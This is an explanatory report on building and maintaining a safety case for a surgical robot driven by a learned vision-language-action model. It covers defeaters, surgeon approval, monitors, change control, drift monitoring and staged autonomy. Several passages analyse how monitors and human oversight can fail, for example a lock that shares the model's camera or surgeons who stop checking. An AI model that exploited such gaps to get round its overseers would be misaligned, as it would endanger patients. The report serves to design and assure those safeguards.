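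  - **Assumption:** the hazard analysis has found every hazard that matters at this level of risk.
  - **Strategy:** show that the device keeps to its task, that a clip or cut on the wrong duct requires both the model and the surgeon to be wrong, and that limits outside the model control the fast hazards.
  - **Task limits:** the device starts only inside its operating domain and stops when it leaves it.
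    - Evidence: in 300 tests just outside a limit, such as 9 mm of cleared duct, the device never started or continued.
    - Evidence: code review and tests show that the session always ends after the second cut.
  - **Model performance:** the model aims at the wrong structure in fewer than 0.5% of operations.
    - Evidence: the model ran silently during 598 operations on different patients and made no wrong choice, according to independent surgeons and patient follow-up.
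    - Evidence: in 40 live pigs, it controlled the instruments without injuring a bile duct.
  - **Monitor:** the instruments stay within their speed and force limits whatever the model commands, and the scissors stay locked until the clips are secure.
    - Evidence: engineers sent 10,000 random commands to the robot, and none broke a limit.
    - Evidence: in 300 trials with a missing or open clip, the scissors never unlocked.
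  - **Handoff:** surgeons approve fewer than 10% of the model's wrong choices, and can take over before the safe state becomes unsafe.
    - Evidence: in simulated operations, surgeons rejected all 29 wrong choices.
    - Evidence: the slowest of 60 takeovers lasted nine seconds, and the safe state held for 15 seconds in live animals.
  - **Updates:** hospitals use exactly the version that the company tested.
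    - Evidence: the device compares its software and weights with stored checksums at every start and refuses to run if they differ.
    - Evidence: the supplier's contract forbids changes without notice, and the release procedure blocks any version that fails the retests.

The figure of one in 2,000 is the 0.5% limit on the model's error rate, from the 598 operations, multiplied by the 10% limit on how often surgeons approve wrong choices, from the 29 rejections. Both limits hold with at least 90% confidence. The figure includes no risk reduction from the monitor, because a monitor that relies on the surgeon's marks can't correct a wrong mark.

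### Attacking the argument

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient. This safety case has at least seven.

**Some anatomy may be missing from the tests.** Suppose one patient in 500 has an unusual duct that ordinary scans miss, and the model always misreads it. There is a 30% chance that none of the 598 operations included such a patient. The top claim could still be true, because these patients would add only 0.2 percentage points to the model's error rate. But if surgeons approved a tenth of the wrong choices, one in ten of these patients would be injured. A low average error rate can hide a small group at very high risk, which is the kind of unfairness that the ethical part of the BIG argument covers. The company can answer this defeater for known variants by collecting recordings of each one, but it stays open for variants that nobody thought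 to collect.

**The 29 wrong choices that the surgeons rejected may have been easier to spot than the errors the final model would make.** The model made no mistakes in the 598 operations, so those wrong choices must have come from somewhere else, perhaps from an older version or from deliberately difficult recordings. If surgeons approved 30% of the final model's real errors, the limit would rise to 0.15%, three times the claim. Improving the model makes this problem worse, because it leaves fewer genuine errors to test surgeons on. Running the model silently at many more hospitals would eventually yield some, but this defeater stays open until then.

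**The surgeon may be too slow or too trusting.** The design mostly addresses slow reactions, since the device waits for approval before each clip and cut, and automatic limits control sudden pushes. The evidence that surgeons can take over in time is limited, because 60 successful takeovers are still consistent with about 5% coming too late. Excessive trust is harder to test, because a surgeon may stop looking after approving thousands of correct clips, and no usability session is long enough to reproduce that. Asking surgeons to mark the duct before they see the model's choice helps, but the company can measure the long-term effect only in hospitals.

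**The monitor may share the model's camera.** If the scissors lock checks for clips using the same camera image as the model, glare could make both detect a clip that isn't there. The 300 trials address this only if they included glare, smoke and a dirty lens. A sensor in the clip applier that measures how far the jaws closed would provide better evidence, because it doesn't depend on the image. It would let the company resolve most of this defeater, though the duct could still be misidentified.

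**The model may have seen the test data in training.** Silent running guards against this well, because the company froze the model before these 598 patients had their operations. This protection fails if the company adjusted the model after looking at the first few hundred results and still counted those patients. The reviewer should ask when the company froze the weights.

**A supplier may change something without telling anyone.** A stored copy and a checksum prevent silent changes to the weights. They don't detect a new batch of cameras with slightly different colours or an update to the camera's processor, either of which would change the images the model receives. The device could photograph a colour card before each operation and not start if the image had changed. This should catch large changes, though it might miss a small one that still matters to the model.

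The surgeon controlled the instruments in all 598 silent-running operations, so the results can't show how errors in the model's own movements would build up. The tests on 40 pigs are relevant evidence, but even with no injuries, the true failure rate could be as high as about 7%. Supervised operations on the first patients would reduce this doubt but not remove it.

The assumption that the hazard list is complete also needs testing. Paterson and colleagues mention an AI tool for diagnosing prostate cancer whose developers had applied AMLAS. Its use in hospitals revealed hazardous conditions that the developers hadn't found during design, including cases in which the tool correctly detected cancer but marked too little of the tissue. A company can't close the defeater that some hazards are missing before release, so it can only show that it searched carefully and will keep looking.

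Several defeaters are still open, so the safety case doesn't yet support its top claim. The company could narrow the claim to a supervised study at a few hospitals, with halting rules and a surgeon who identifies the duct by fluorescence as well as by eye. The company shouldn't keep the current claim and describe the open defeaters as "residual risks", because nobody has estimated how large those risks are.

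### Whether the methods fit a general-purpose controller

Existing methods work well for the system around a learned, general-purpose controller and only partly for the controller itself.

| Step | What carries over | What the step assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Define the operating context (SACE) | The written domain and the checks before starting | A complete and correct description |
| Set system requirements and design (SACE) | Speed limits, locks, approvals and safe states | Very little that fails here |
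| Set requirements for the model (AMLAS) | "Aim only at the marked structure" | A right answer for each input |
| Justify the data (AMLAS) | Checks on the surgical recordings | Knowledge of all the training data |
| Verify the model (AMLAS) | Independent tests on new patients | A range of inputs that tests or proofs can cover |
| Deploy and monitor (AMLAS) | Tests on the final computer | A way to tell during use that the model is wrong |

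SACE's pattern includes the claim that the operating context completely and correctly defines the scope of safe operation, yet Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can list every scenario in an open environment. A surgical company should use the pattern's structure but weaken this claim.

AMLAS fits a VLA less well than it fits a stop-sign detector. A person can label each picture with the sign's position, and the developers can count how often the model agrees. Choosing which duct to clip is similar enough for the method to work. The path to the duct is harder to check this way, because several paths may be equally good, and one that looks fine frame by frame may still stretch the tissue too far. Paterson and colleagues say that AMLAS focuses on supervised learning for perception and prediction, and that they are mainly concerned with traditional rather than generative models. They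 also say it needs further work for reinforcement learning, although the sepsis example shows that parts of it already help there.

The size of the model limits how far it can be verified. Engineers can add simulated fog to an image until a detector fails, and can sometimes prove that it won't fail below a certain level of fog. Adding smoke to surgical images in the same way would be a useful test of the clipping model. However, the methods for proving such limits can't yet handle networks as large as many that industry uses.

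One way around this is to confine the proof to a small part of the system. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) splits a robot's policy into a large controller and a compact safety module that existing tools can analyse. The researchers certified the module for large regions of its inputs and ran an indoor navigation policy on a physical robot without retraining the policy. For a surgical device, a proof about such a module could show that the instrument stays away from a marked point, but not that the point is on the correct duct.

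Another approach puts learned checks around a general-purpose model. *LEASH* (November 2026) adds a review of the task, each action and each irreversible operation. It reduced harm with all six foundation models tested, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The review of irreversible operations resembles the approval before each cut. However, the reviewing model also judges from the visual context, so the shared-camera defeater still applies. *LEASH* also states that robots controlled by foundation models still lack comprehensive safety evaluation.

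Ramnauth and colleagues point out that foundation-model systems typically have no certified region of operation and no verified fallback with precise rules for switching to it. A surgical company can build both with established methods. It can then write a defensible safety case if the clearly specified parts prevent most of the serious harm. If safety depends mainly on the model choosing correctly, the company can still follow every step of AMLAS and SACE but will end up with a statistical claim about the patients it happened to test.

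### Disagreements about safety cases

AMLAS, SACE and the BIG argument extend established methods, on the view that these still apply to AI once the missing parts are added. SCSWG's *Guidance on the Through-Life Assurance of Engineered Complex Systems* (2026) describes traditional tools as inadequate for complex systems whose behaviour can't be explained from their parts. But it still offers methods that add to the traditional ones, as well as some that replace them.

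Feakins and colleagues criticize safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. They argue that AI researchers borrowed the name but neglected much of the engineering practice. In their account, these researchers mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft engines, by contrast, are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and testing is only one part of the argument. Habli helped write this critique and also AMLAS, SACE and the BIG argument, which extend safety cases to AI.

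Lee and colleagues describe almost the opposite trend and largely accept it. Developers discover what a model can do only after training it, so its safety case has to rely more on what the system does than on how they designed it. This is a fair reply to the engine comparison, because nobody can explain why a VLA chose one duct over another in the way an engineer can explain why a turbine blade has a certain thickness.

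I think the critics have the stronger argument in practice for the clipping device, even though Lee and colleagues describe the model correctly.

Behavioural tests can't demonstrate an injury rate as low as one in 2,000 at a realistic cost, so locks, limits and approvals have to prevent much of the harm. Feakins and colleagues also prioritise eliminating a hazard over reducing it. A company that followed this order would start its safety case before training, by asking whether a VLA needs to choose the movements at all. A learned model could instead mark the duct, and ordinary software could place the clips.

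This advice is harder to follow when a company buys its model. The company can keep a hazard log from the first day and choose its surgical recordings to match the logged hazards, but it can't change the data the supplier trained the model on.

Other critics think safety cases encourage bad reasoning, because someone who has to argue that a system is safe tends to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, made this criticism in 2011. More recently, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that AI developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

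Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risks throughout development, and that Greenblatt's complaint applies more to the AI versions than to the original practice. This is only partly convincing, because it describes how companies should write safety cases, and the Nimrod review found that experienced people in an established industry had let one become a paperwork exercise.

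Some AI researchers propose that reviewers read the safety case alongside a risk case, which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, and that the UK Ministry of Defence considered the idea and rejected it. That history doesn't rule out using both. For the clipping device, a separate team with access to all the test data and no stake in the launch date could write the strongest case against release.

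The company could also test its reviewers by planting ten errors in a copy of the safety case, such as a test report for an older version of the model or a patient who appears in both the training and test data. If the reviewers found only four, their approval of the real document would be weak evidence that it is sound. A regulator could ask which defeaters made the company change the device or narrow a claim. If none did, the company probably wrote the argument after it had decided to sell the device.

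## Keeping the safety case true after release

A safety case that passes review describes the clipping device as the company tested it. Hospitals may use the device for ten years, while its software, equipment, patients and surgeons all change. Any of these changes can mean that a claim in the safety case is no longer true.

| Change | Claim it could make false | Possible early sign |
|---|---|---|
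| The company retrains the model | The model rarely aims at the wrong structure | Worse results on stored test scenes |
| The supplier updates the base model | Hospitals use the version that the company tested | Different outputs for the same fixed pictures |
| A hospital buys new cameras or instruments | The device measures positions as accurately as in the tests | More blocked commands at that hospital |
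| More patients have scarred tissue | Injuries are rare on average | More refused starts and handoffs |
| Surgeons get used to the device | Surgeons catch most of the model's wrong choices | Shorter pauses before approval |

The last two can happen without anyone changing the device. Lenz points out that US quality rules require a company to re-verify a released device when the company changes its design, but that generative AI may drift without a discrete change. A model's results can drift even when its weights are fixed, as in the earlier example of a hospital with more scarred patients. Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues say in *Regulating Digital Surgery to Balance Safety and Innovation* that regulators give too little direction on how to detect and respond to this kind of drift.

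### Predetermined change control plans

In the US, a company generally needs a new submission before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the company get permission for specific changes in advance. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers AI devices on all three routes to market. It asks for three documents:

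- The **description of modifications** lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the company expects afterwards.
- The **modification protocol** explains how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and deliver the update. It includes pass marks fixed in advance.
- The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others.

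The FDA recommends that the plan list a limited number of specific changes that the company can verify. If a new version misses a pass mark and the company can't resolve the failure, it has to record the failure and not release the change. The company also has to follow its own protocol. In one of the agency's examples, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol, so it needs a new submission even though the plan listed the change.

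A plan also can't take a device outside its intended use. The table gives a plausible reading for the clipping device.

| Change | Could it fit a plan? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on more recordings from the same cameras and kinds of patient | Possibly | The FDA lists this type of change |
| Support a newer endoscope that meets set image specifications | Possibly | One FDA example adds smartphones to skin software in this way |
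| Improve results for patients with obesity, who are already in the domain | Possibly | The FDA allows some changes for a subgroup of the original patients |
| Add fluorescence images as an input | Probably not | It is a new kind of picture with its own failures |
| Replace the base model | Probably not | Nobody can specify a model that doesn't exist yet |
| Treat acutely inflamed gallbladders | No | It changes which patients the device is for |
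| Remove the surgeon's approval | No | It changes how the device works with the surgeon and removes a main safeguard |

Even the "possibly" rows are uncertain, because the FDA considers each device's risks and says that a change acceptable for one device may not be for another. The FDA's closest example to the clipping device is probably the ventilator software, but a clinician still enters the ventilator's settings. UpDoc's plan keeps the dosing algorithm deterministic, so it is not a precedent for retraining a model that cuts. The company would do well to start with a small plan, perhaps covering only the newer endoscope. If it can't agree on a plan with the FDA, the agency may still authorise the device without one.

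The FDA will also consider plans to update the model automatically, or differently at each hospital. Neither kind of plan suits the clipping device. If each of 15 hospitals had its own version, the company would have to test 15 models, with a fifteenth of the data on each.

Other countries may eventually accept similar plans. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) reports that an international forum of device regulators has published guidance meant to harmonise such plans. The guidance covers only software, so it wouldn't apply to hardware changes such as a redesigned clip applier.

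### A new version of the base model

Suppose the supplier of the general-purpose VLA releases a second version that estimates depth more accurately in glare. The maker of the clipping device would have to repeat the surgical fine-tuning on the new version, so every weight in the finished model could change.

**Version pinning.** Hospitals should keep running the old version until the company decides otherwise. This is easy if the weights are stored on the device's own computer. With an online service, keeping the old version depends on the supplier, so Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate pinned versions and notice of changes. It has also suggested rerunning a fixed test every night to catch unannounced model changes. The company can then decide whether it needs the new version. If glare rarely causes trouble in practice, staying with a model whose faults it knows may be safer.

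**Impact analysis.** If the company goes ahead, it should check every claim in the safety case against the change.

| Part of the safety case | With the new base model | Work needed |
|---|---|---|
| Task limits | Uncertain | Repeat the tests just outside the operating domain |
| Model performance | No longer supported | Measure the error rate again and repeat some animal tests |
| Monitor | Probably still valid | Check the timing and a sample of random commands |
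| Handoff | Uncertain | Test surgeons on the new model's wrong choices |
| Updates | Needs revision | Replace the checksums and check that old versions can't load by accident |

A change in timing is easy to miss when a new model is released. If the new model takes 0.4 seconds to produce a movement instead of the 0.3 seconds assumed earlier, an instrument moving at 10 mm per second travels an extra millimetre based on an outdated image.

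The company can retest the new model on its stored recordings in a few hours. Suppose the two versions choose different structures in 40 of 5,000 scenes, and independent surgeons judge the new version right in 28 of these and the old one right in 12. The new version is better on average, but it makes 12 errors that the old one didn't. If several of these errors would put a clip on the main bile duct, the company shouldn't release the new version. Reviewing only the disagreements saves a lot of work, but it misses scenes in which both versions make the same mistake.

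As with the first release, the final test needs scenes that the team hasn't used to choose between candidates. The FDA asks companies with a PCCP to compare each new version with the original device as well as with the previous version. This is a good rule for any update, because if each version is allowed to be 0.1 percentage points worse than the last, five updates could double an error rate of 0.5% even if each one passed its comparison with the previous version.

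Recordings can't show how the new model's own movements would affect tissue, so the company also has to repeat tests on the robot and in animals. It would then probably need a new FDA submission.

**Staged release.** After authorisation, the company could run the new version silently at three hospitals, then let it control the instruments there for 200 operations before offering it to others. Surgeons would still approve each clip and cut. Suppose the old version chose the wrong structure in 0.5% of operations, and the company halts the release at the fourth wrong choice. This rule would stop a new version with the same error rate about 2% of the time, and one with five times that rate 74% of the time. It would stop a version with twice the rate only 14% of the time, so monitoring has to continue after the 200 operations.

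**Rollback.** The old version of the model should stay on each device, ready to use, and the company should decide beforehand what would make it switch back. The company also has to test the switch, because the old model may not work properly with newer robot software. The device should change versions only between operations and display the version in use, since a surgeon who works at two hospitals may otherwise expect the wrong behaviour.

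### What to record and when to raise an alarm

For each operation, the device should record the software version, the camera images, the model's commands and what the robot did. It should also log every monitor intervention, approval, rejection, takeover and stop, and the time of each. Hospitals need to add what happened to the patient over the following months.

The safety case should define a near miss before the device is released. For the clipping device, a near miss could be any time the model aimed at an unmarked structure or tried to cut without secure clips, and a monitor or surgeon prevented harm. Near misses are much more common than injuries, so tracking them reveals a problem sooner.

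The table shows how many operations the company needs to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubled rate, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The normal rates are assumptions, as are the 15 hospitals with 200 operations each per year.

| Event | Normal rate | Operations needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bile duct injury | 0.05% | 18,200 | 6 years |
| Surgeon rejects the model's target | 0.5% | 1,820 | 7 months |
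| Monitor blocks a command | 5% | 182 | 3 weeks |

In each row, the company would expect about nine events at the normal rate and 18 at the doubled rate, and would raise the alarm at 15. A company that waited for injuries would expect nine extra injuries before it had good evidence of a problem.

These figures are for a single check at the end of the period. If the company checked the total every week against the same kind of limit, it would get many more false alarms. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart avoids this. The company could keep a running score, adding 1 for each rejected target, subtracting 0.0073 after every operation, and never letting the score fall below zero. It would raise the alarm when the score reached 4. At the normal rejection rate, this gives a false alarm roughly once in 12,000 operations, or every four years. If the rate doubles, the alarm comes after about 1,100 operations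 on average, or four to five months.

The company has to choose such thresholds, and the response to each alarm, before release, because someone who sets a threshold after seeing the data can always find one that hasn't been crossed. The company could, for example, investigate at a score of 4 and return to silent running at 6. A single clip on the main bile duct should trigger an investigation whatever the score.

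Rejections are a seriously flawed measure because they also fall when surgeons stop checking the model's choices. If surgeons used to catch 90% of wrong targets and now catch 45%, the number of rejections halves and the device appears to have improved. The company should also set an alarm for unusually few rejections and track how long surgeons take to approve. If surgeons mark the duct before they see the model's choice, the device can count disagreements directly. Independent surgeons should keep reviewing a sample of recordings, as they did during silent running.

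An average over all hospitals can also hide a problem at one of them. If one hospital's rate rises fivefold and the other 14 stay the same, the overall rate rises by only 27%. Each hospital needs its own chart, though a chart based on 200 operations a year will be slow to show a change.

Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI*, another law firm's summary of the FDA's discussion paper, says that monitoring may need to cover the underlying foundation model as well as the manufacturer's own. The manufacturer should therefore ask its supplier about failures in other products built on the same model. For example, if a warehouse robot misjudges the distance to shiny plastic, a medical device that uses the same model may misjudge the distance to wet tissue.

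### Reporting injuries and malfunctions

Monitoring doesn't replace the legal duty to report. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI software leaves this duty to existing rules. A manufacturer must report any death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it happened again. It normally has 30 days after learning of the event, or five working days if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. A manufacturer that corrects or recalls devices to reduce a health risk must report that within ten working days, and a rollback could count as such a correction.

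It is hard to say when a learned model has malfunctioned. If the model aims at the main bile duct and the surgeon rejects the target, no part has broken and nobody is hurt, and the company might argue that one wrong target in 200 operations is within its specification. The cautious reading is still that the company should report the error, because it would be likely to cause a serious injury if a surgeon missed it. At 3,000 operations a year, one such error in 200 would mean about 15 reports, and the company should discuss with the FDA beforehand how to submit them.

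Guzman and colleagues warn that when device manufacturers and software developers work together, it can be unclear who is responsible for monitoring safety and reporting incidents. For the clipping device, the companies involved are its maker, the robot's maker and the VLA's supplier. Their contracts should state who receives the logs, who investigates, and how quickly each company must tell the others about a fault.

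### Safety cases updated from operating data

Most companies update a safety case by hand. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite a survey that found this work costly and prone to error. The survey also found that companies tend to overestimate the impact of a change, so they redo evidence that was still valid.

One proposal is to link the safety argument to the device's operating data. Each claim in the GSN diagram carries a machine-readable label for the assumption behind it, and software marks the claim as reopened if the data violate that assumption. Other labels set a minimum confidence score, such as 0.95, and the claim also reopens if its score falls below the minimum. After an update, the software sorts claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. It then ranks the claims that need new evidence by cost and importance, and a plan for each specifies a new proof, a simulation or a manual review.

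For the clipping device, if the typical pause before approval fell below one second, the claim that surgeons catch most wrong choices could be reopened automatically. Otherwise, an engineer might see the shorter pauses without remembering which claim depended on their length.

Most of the proposal is still a design. Abeywickrama and colleagues built only the part that works before release, a plug-in that redraws the argument when certain verification results change. They demonstrated it on the nuclear inspection robot, using a mathematical model of its behaviour. Results from their other verification tool still need manual links, and they have not yet tested on a real robot the parts that respond to operating data.

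Software can update a confidence score even when the argument behind it no longer makes sense. If surgeons stopped reviewing the model's proposals and so rejected fewer of them, the score might rise. Readers could also easily mistake a confidence score of 0.95 for a claim that 95% of patients are safe. The company could let software reopen claims but require a person to close them. Abeywickrama and colleagues similarly reserve manual work for high-stakes claims. The company also has to keep every earlier version of the safety case so that an investigator can see what the company believed on the day of an injury.

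### Widening autonomy in stages

Operating data can also justify giving a device more freedom. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions after the fact until the 500th patient, and then check a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The pilot lasts a year and covers only treatments applied to the skin (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). Utah is also trying AI for prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy plans (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*).

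The early stages can detect only common errors. If physicians find no serious errors in the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, or 0.6% if they find none in the first 500. Weekly samples detect errors even more slowly. If a physician checked 20 prescriptions a week and 1% were wrong, finding the first error would take about five weeks on average, and other patients would be using the wrong cream in the meantime. This seems tolerable for acne because most harms from a cream are mild and the patient can stop using it.

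Only Utah's first stage applies directly to the clipping device. Reviewing a clip on the main bile duct after it is placed helps the next patient but not the one being operated on. A weekly sample would be worse, because it could miss the injury until the patient fell ill.

The company can still widen the device's use in stages, as long as a surgeon approves every irreversible action. It could lift the first human study's restrictions on surgeons, hospitals and patients one at a time. It could also drop pauses before reversible movements, such as the approach to the duct, if speed and force limits stayed in place throughout. Each stage should require good results and a set number of patients, and the device should return to the previous stage after an alarm. Changing which patients are treated or how the device is supervised would probably require new FDA submissions.

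Removing the approvals themselves would require far more evidence. Without surgeons to reject wrong choices, the model alone would have to meet the assumed limit of one injury in 2,000 patients, and the company would need 5,990 operations without a wrong choice to support that with 95% confidence. It could collect these in about two years while surgeons still approved every step, so the test would not expose patients to the extra risk. But removing the approvals would save less than half a minute per operation, which is a small benefit compared with losing a chance to prevent an irreversible injury.
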